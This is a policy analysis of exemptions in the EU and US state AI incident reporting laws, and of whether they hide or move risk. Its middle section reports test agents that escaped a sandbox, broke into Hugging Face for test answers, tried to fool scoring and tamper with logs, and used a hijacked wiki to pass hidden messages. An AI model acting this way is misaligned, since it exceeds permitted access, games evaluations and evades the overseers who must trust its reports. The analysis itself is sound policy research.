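# Exemptions in AI incident reporting laws, and whether they move risk to those who need not report

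## What must be reported when an AI system goes wrong, and who is left out?

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority that an AI system has caused or could have caused serious harm. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require certain AI developers to send these reports. The same laws include exemptions, or carve-outs, for other developers, some government bodies and some kinds of work.

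Reporting AI incidents is much like reporting notifiable diseases. A doctor who sees a case of measles must tell the health department, even though the doctor did nothing wrong. A single case means little, but if three clinics near the same school each report one in the same week, the department knows where to send vaccine. This works only if nearly every doctor takes part. If the clinics on one side of town are exempt, the department will see no cases there, even if those clinics are full of sick children.

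AI incident reports serve much the same purpose. In draft guidance on the EU's AI law, the European Commission (2025) gave several reasons for them, including holding companies responsible for the safety of their products and letting authorities correct faults in time. New York's legislature added a reason particular to AI, which is that reports help the government notice when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm guide act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

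An exemption can damage a reporting system in two ways. If a law exempts military contractors, it might cause displacement, where a company hands a dangerous project to a contractor because the contractor need not report. It might also cause concealment, where the contractor does the same work it would have done anyway but its accidents go unrecorded. The authority cannot tell the two apart, so it helps to know exactly what each law covers.

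### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires incident reports from providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and providers of the largest general-purpose models (Article 55). A provider is roughly whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under their own name.

"High-risk" is a legal category. It covers sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or judging credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products that other EU laws already regulate, which Annex I lists. The duty under Article 73 arises when such a system causes a "serious incident". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

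- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants can cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. But it only covers harm that actually occurs. If a hospital's AI system ranks a dying patient as non-urgent and a nurse catches the mistake before it causes harm, there is no serious incident, even though other hospitals might want to know about the error.

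The deadline depends on the harm. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. To meet the deadline, a provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days to act.

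Article 73 requires two groups to report only breaches of fundamental rights: providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and providers of AI in medical devices. These exemptions are fairly easy to defend because the providers must still report other harms through a substitute channel, meaning another body that receives the reports instead.

Many pages, among them artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), give August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose short name is the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since complicated that answer. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk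 systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, therefore lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products.

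That is right on paper, but in practice the duty covers almost no systems yet. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which decides which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems that reach the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly after that date. The timeline on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, also has the rules for high-risk systems starting in December 2027 and August 2028. The safest reading is therefore that authorities cannot count on receiving Article 73 reports before December 2027. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a court could disagree.

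According to Recital 39 of the amendment, the grace period covers a whole "type and model". If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling more afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Other providers have no end date, so they could in principle avoid the reporting duty for years by leaving an old design unchanged.

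The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. If they do, the substitute reporting rules will start at about the time they are needed.

Article 55 is simpler and already in use. It applies to some general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A model is covered if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of covered models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must do so "without undue delay", but Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

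A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the Article 55 duty. Its ninth commitment gives signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, and the Commission published a matching form on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). Article 55 is now the main European reporting duty for the most capable models. It has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. By November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

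### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are similar. California's SB 53 came first, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) followed, and a 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says it largely follows the other two.

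All three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under Article 55 in Europe but under none of the state laws. The state laws also cover only "foundation models", which have broad training data and general-purpose output, so a specialised system that only designs proteins or steers cars is not covered, however much computing its training took.

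A second threshold applies to large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York originally based this threshold on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same figure for Illinois.

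Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, and must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a detailed safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit.

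In New York, though, the penalties cover fewer developers than the duty to report. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when "a large frontier developer" fails to report an incident. It provides no such penalty for smaller developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't. This may work rather like an exemption, though it isn't strictly one.

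The event that a developer must report is a "critical safety incident". New York's text, which matches California's on this point, lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
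- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

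These definitions leave out a great deal. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and sell them abroad, that is not a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Or suppose a model escapes its developer's control and wipes a company's servers, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries. Because the damage is well below $1 billion, on a natural reading the developer has nothing to report unless the model also deceived the developer. In Europe the same event could count as serious harm to property. Only the deception category requires no harm, which makes it the one real near-miss rule in the state laws, and it excludes deception that arises in a test designed to provoke it.

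The states differ more on timing than on substance.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has facts to support a reasonable belief | has facts to support a reasonable belief |
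| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority |
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, a well-founded suspicion of an incident is enough to start it, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains for the Illinois law. In California, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ends.

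Incident reporting duties in Illinois probably start on 1 January 2027, but law firms describe the start date differently. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect on that date, with the framework and audit duties following later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reports in a long list of duties that opens with the words "beginning January 1, 2028". That date may well apply only to the first item, the safety framework.

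The public will see little of what developers report. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only a yearly summary of anonymized, combined figures. California's summaries start in January 2027 and New York's a year later. As of December 2026, nobody outside government can look up how many incidents frontier developers have reported to California or compare that number with what exempt parties have experienced.

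### No general federal duty

As of December 2026, no US federal statute imposes a general duty to report AI incidents, though federal rules for particular products, such as medical devices, can cover AI failures in those products. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, Capitol News Illinois quoted him as complaining that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI, so this could change in 2027.

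Each state can recognise federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that meets them then satisfies the state's reporting duty too. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each federal report. The California provision, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, has no such condition. If federal reporting begins, California's emergency office might stop receiving reports directly from developers and would then depend on what federal agencies chose to pass on.

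*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a comparison of possible reporting systems, found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

### Four kinds of omission

A coverage gap is any harmful event that nobody is required to report. Some gaps come from exemptions. Others come from narrow definitions, and lawmakers do not always seem to have noticed these. It is useful to sort gaps by what a developer would have to change to fall outside the reporting duty.

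Some omissions depend on who the party is, most clearly those created by the computing threshold. New York also defines a "person" as nongovernmental, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would not count as a frontier developer. It exempts Empire AI, a publicly funded computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research. The state laws don't require users to report. A bank that sees a frontier model go badly wrong on its own systems may report it, like any member of the public, but doesn't have to. Article 73, by contrast, has no minimum size, so a ten-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications will have the same reporting duty as a multinational.

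Other omissions depend on purpose, so the same system can be covered in one use and exempt in another. The AI Act exempts systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, so it still covers dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses. California and New York instead exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If a federal agency lawfully used a model and many people died, the deaths would therefore not count as harm from a catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control category would still apply if the developer had lost control of the model, because that category does not mention catastrophic risk.

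An AI system's stage of development affects reporting duties mainly in Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but still covers tests in real-world conditions. The US state laws have no such exemption, so they are stricter than the AI Act on this point. They require reports of any critical safety incident involving a frontier model, released or not, and their reporting forms include a question about whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use.

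The last group depends on the type of event, and it includes the near misses, thefts without injury and mid-sized losses described above. A company can move a project to an exempt party, give it an exempt purpose or keep it at an exempt stage, but it cannot easily ensure that its incidents are of an exempt type. Gaps based on the type of event will therefore mostly hide risk, whereas the others could, in principle, also move it.

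| Law | By party | By purpose | By stage of work | By type of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models without systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations); machinery makers, until their own rules apply | Exclusively military, defence or national security use; systems and models solely for scientific research | Testing before market release, except in real-world conditions; older high-risk systems with unchanged designs | Near misses; harm that is not "serious"; most harms that medical-device or equivalent EU rules already cover |
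| California SB 53 | Developers at or below 10^26 operations (reports on smaller models are voluntary); users | Lawful federal activity, within the catastrophic-risk definition | None as such; deception in tests designed to provoke it | Theft or loss of control without injury; most harm below the catastrophic level |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers at or below 10^26 operations; users; government bodies; Empire AI | Academic research at accredited colleges in the state; lawful federal activity, as in California | As in California | As in California |
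| Illinois SB 315 | Developers at or below 10^26 operations; users | Largely modelled on California and New York | Largely modelled on California and New York | Largely modelled on California and New York; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

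## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about these gaps?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Lawmakers wrote the reporting laws with large developers like OpenAI in mind, and OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". But California's emergency office concluded that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, and lawyers still disagree about whether EU law required a report.

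### The Hugging Face breach

To test how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI gave them very difficult hacking exercises and switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but some of them reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, played a smaller part.

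OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the break-in to about 10 July. Hugging Face's own staff stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. A security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company linked it to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore spoke quickly once it knew, but it was much slower to find out. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant.

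On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine what OpenAI knew when, or whether it acted properly on what it knew, but a regulator would probably have started with those questions.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 covers OpenAI and applies to unreleased models, so the breach was exempt because of the type of event, not the company's size or the stage of its work. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In the quoted remark, Snow did not say which part of the definition the breach failed to meet, but comparing it with the four kinds of critical safety incident gives a fairly clear answer.

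| Kind of critical safety incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, with death or injury | Very little, since the agents were after test answers | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Models left their test environment and attacked another company | Death or injury |
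| Deception of the developer | Attempts to tamper with logs, in a test of something other than deception | Perhaps a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. The breach fell outside that category only because it was too small.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the breach met all of that category's conditions.

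One condition for reporting is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply used every means available to solve the task. The evidence of deception is now stronger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the outside investigation, reported that agents spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. These findings came out more than two weeks after Snow spoke to the legislature.

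The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills, and nothing in the public record suggests that it was trying to get its models to deceive it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was too broad in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

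The hardest condition is that the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is far less severe than one that kills dozens of people. But OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That makes it awkward for OpenAI to maintain that the incident showed no material increase in catastrophic risk. The emergency office's conclusion is defensible, but OpenAI could also have made a reasonable case for reporting.

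Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law requires a report only after the developer has shown what the report should help to find out. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or how much more dangerous the model has turned out to be, until somebody has investigated, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

The New York and Illinois laws share California's definition, so the result would have been the same there even if their reporting duties had already begun. Their shorter deadlines would not have mattered, because the event did not meet the definition.

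### The dispute over EU law

In Europe, whether an incident must be reported depends on the stage of work as well as the type of event. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before release, except in real-world conditions. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers whose models are on the market.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters reads these provisions strictly. On this reading, the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because the main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. It is unclear whether the evaluation became a real-world test when the models entered Hugging Face's systems, since OpenAI had not set out to test anything there.

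Another part of the Act also supports the strict reading. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. That exclusion has no exception for real-world testing, so the research model might fall outside the definition even if Article 2(8) did not protect OpenAI.

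The broad reading depends on what it means to place a model on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's, might qualify, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use is enough, the research model was already on the market and the exemption does not apply. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued more generally to MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that has started operating in the real world. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI's breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

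The strict reading is closer to the wording, but the broad reading better fits the purpose, since a developer's strongest models may run internally with the fewest safeguards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption did reach this far.

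GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach could trigger the reporting duty, whatever the status of the research model. OpenAI's first statement contrasted Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on the market. If so, the testing exemption would not obviously cover it. According to OpenAI, Sol agents reproduced one of the methods used in the attack and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. This argument is an inference from OpenAI's wording, and no regulator has publicly endorsed it.

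All of this would matter only if the breach was a "serious incident". Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, and no critical infrastructure suffered an irreversible disruption. That leaves serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, which might include a serious enough privacy breach. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had already warned that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. So even without the testing exemption, the breach might not have to be reported.

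OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, so the legal uncertainty did not keep this breach from the regulator. The notification does not show that the law required it, since a cautious company may report an event when it is unsure whether it has to.

Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and more than 30 companies received one, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the Office had judged OpenAI's and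 Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information.

As of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might therefore pursue the companies without deciding whether they had to file incident reports. The breach also happened before the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, which may give OpenAI another argument.

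### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

Other incidents took longer to come to light. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and, over two months, wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI's monitoring missed this and outside researchers found it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, several months after it happened and, according to Reuters, weeks after the company's leaders learned of it.

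OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, but the agents stole nothing from the wiki and did no measurable damage.

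In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules are meant to prevent this kind of delay, because the deadline runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But a report to a US state or to the AI Office would not have gone to Australia, so the Australian government might not have been told even if OpenAI had fully complied with those laws.

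At least one other incident produced no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not filed one for the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI notified the Office about Hugging Face, filed a report about the wiki incident and filed nothing on RubyGems. Without a clear definition of a serious incident, outsiders cannot tell whether these different responses reflect the law or the company's own judgement.

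### Covered companies, uncovered events

OpenAI and Anthropic are not exempt parties. The American laws did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach because they do not cover that type of event. It is unclear whether European law required one, because of both the type of event and the stage of work at which it occurred. Abolishing every exemption for small developers, universities and the military would not have changed OpenAI's legal position in July.

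There is also no sign of displacement. OpenAI had reason to test its models before release without a legal exemption, and it switched off their safeguards to measure what they could do. These cases are closer to concealment, in the sense that the law would have allowed the incidents to go unreported, although OpenAI chose to publish a great deal about the largest of them.

This evidence is biased because it includes only incidents that large companies disclosed or that victims, researchers or journalists noticed. A defence contractor or a small developer could have had a similar incident without anyone outside finding out. These cases show that the gaps for stage and event are important, but they can't show that the gaps for exempt parties are small.

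### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research group on AI policy, makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an AI agent's actions to their source;
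- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out "safe harbours", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan and carry out repairs, and make sure that other companies learn from the failure.

The first two recommendations directly address the gaps in the Hugging Face case and could have made a practical difference. If California had required a report within fifteen days whenever agents reached the internet without permission, even if they did no harm, OpenAI would have had to report its late-May observation by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. The emergency office might not have known what to do with the report, but OpenAI would have had to decide what the signs meant while it could still act on them.

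Tracing would help with a different problem, which is that a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know it caused. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. The wiki case shows the limits of any reporting duty even more clearly, because OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' activity altogether.

Arnold and Llerena would also require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would go further and base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from a report. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced biological or hacking abilities, or a security failure could each be enough to trigger it. Such a rule would need frequent adjustment, so they want regulators to be able to refine it without new legislation.

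Arnold and Llerena also want fuller reports. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a compulsory report to California on the Hugging Face breach could have contained less information than OpenAI's own blog posts. Arnold and Llerena would let authorities investigate and ask for details, such as how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. To limit the burden of reporting, they would let companies send a brief notice during an emergency and a full report later, and cover less urgent matters in periodic reports. They would also let state agencies share their findings with federal authorities and allied governments.

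California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. This is a reasonable objection to widening the reporting duty, because a very broad rule could bring in more reports than the office can handle. METR, which tests frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and reporting every attempt would be useless.

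But a rule can be much wider than SB 53 without going that far. For example, it could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. This would cover the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal and Anthropic's three cases, but not ordinary cheating inside a test. It would probably not produce many reports. In late July, OpenAI said that its review had found only "a small number" of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services. OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

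## How could an exemption move risk rather than only hide it?

OpenAI did not have to change anything to keep the Hugging Face breach out of California's records, because the law did not cover that type of event. To avoid reporting incidents that the law does cover, a company would have to do something, such as train a smaller model, hire a contractor, rename a project or move it to another state. Whether that step makes anyone less safe depends on what it changes besides the duty to report.

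Concealment changes only the record, so the public loses information and whatever safety would have come from it. Displacement also changes who does the work. The new party may be more careless than the old one (or, occasionally, more careful), so displacement can cause accidents that would not otherwise have happened. A substitute channel for confidential reports would fix most concealment, but it would not stop a company from giving work to a contractor with worse engineers.

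### Why a missing report proves little

A New York City law shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit of the tools' bias. Each employer decides for itself whether its tools fall under the law, much as an AI developer decides whether an event is a critical safety incident, although the New York law is not an incident reporting law.

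For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, which outsiders cannot tell apart. For example, an employer might have no AI hiring tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have kept an audit private to avoid trouble. The city has not done much better, even with its legal powers. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

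One employer said that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. This is avoidance, but it moved risk only if the company used the tools more in other cities as a result. Otherwise, it ended the risk to New York applicants without moving it elsewhere.

An incident can also be missing from public databases for reasons unrelated to any exemption. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an incident must pass to be included. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it, and whoever runs the database must then pick up the report and count it as within scope. An exemption mainly removes the obligation to disclose, whereas the German wiki incident failed at the first filter, detection.

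### Four routes out of a reporting duty

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies might get around the EU's AI Act through "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It covers only tactics that obey the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and benefit the company using them. It sorts these into three tiers, in which a company stays outside the Act's scope, claims one of its exemptions, or gets itself into a category with lighter duties.

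The tactics are mostly hypotheses, which Yew and colleagues support with examples from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified. For the AI Act, they found "little documentation of avoision in the wild", which they put down to the Act being new. The list below therefore covers tactics companies could use, and isn't evidence of how many have used them.

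**Staying below a threshold.** Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would bring it under the three US state laws. It cuts the run to 9 × 10^25 and makes up the lost ability in some other way. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for this, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists;
- reusing components of existing models;
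- expanding a trained model instead of starting again;
- letting the finished model compute for longer on each question.

The last of these needs no extra training, and none of the laws that *Beyond Training* compares ties any duty to the computing done when a model is used. Yew and colleagues add distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a small one that performs nearly as well.

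The AI Act closes part of this route. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so both probably count towards the European threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed that threshold anyway.

If the smaller model is weaker, the developer has reduced the risk, and the public has lost little. If the model is just as capable, the developer is doing much the same work without the duty to report, so the exemption hides risk more than it moves it. The exemption does move risk if customers leave a covered developer for an exempt one because the exempt one sells a similar model more cheaply or asks them fewer questions.

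**Handing work to an exempt firm.** A company can pay a smaller firm to do a dangerous task and take back only the results. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the incentive to do this in industries where workers fell ill many years after exposure to a hazard. A large company that expects to pay damages decades later has reason to leave the hazardous step to a small firm, which may have closed before anyone sues.

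AI incidents usually come to light faster than cancers do, but risk could move to exempt firms in a similar way. A developer might hire a ten-person firm to test hacking agents on live systems. If the contractor used the developer's frontier model, the US state laws would probably still require the developer to report any critical safety incident it learned about. Hiring a contractor is therefore most effective for avoiding reports when the contractor has its own model below the threshold, or when the contract ensures that the developer never learns what went wrong. Yew and colleagues describe a milder version in Europe, where a provider defines its system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for anything else takes on the provider's duties.

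A company could relabel a product team's work as research to use the AI Act's exemption for scientific research, which does not clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

Relabeling a project to fit an exemption does not by itself make the project more dangerous, so it mainly hides risk. How easy it is to relabel a project depends on the exemption's wording. To use the military exemption honestly, a company would have to give up the system's civilian customers, because dual-use systems stay covered. It would give up much less by calling the system research.

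**Moving to an exempt stage or place.** On the strict reading of the AI Act, a developer need not report what happens in internal tests of an unreleased model. It could delay release for longer than it needs to, while its own staff use the model every day. This would not avoid the reporting duty in California, New York or Illinois, where it also covers unreleased models.

Yew and colleagues imagine a company that runs its AI outside the EU and passes the output to an employee, also outside the EU, whose decision then affects people in Europe. The company could argue that nobody uses the AI's output in the EU, because Europeans receive a human decision. That argument might well fail, because the Act's recitals extend its scope to foreign providers whose output is intended for use in the EU, specifically to prevent such workarounds.

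### Uber's move to Arizona

The clearest documented case of these last two routes involves self-driving cars. In December 2016, Uber began testing 16 of them in San Francisco without the permit California required. Permit holders had to report every crash and, each year, how often a human driver had taken over from the software.

Uber first tried relabelling its cars. It argued that they were not "autonomous" under California law's definition because a person sat in the driver's seat. Twenty other companies had obtained permits. According to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016), Uber's Anthony Levandowski denied that the company was trying to avoid disclosing accidents.

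The day after California revoked the registration of Uber's self-driving cars, Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

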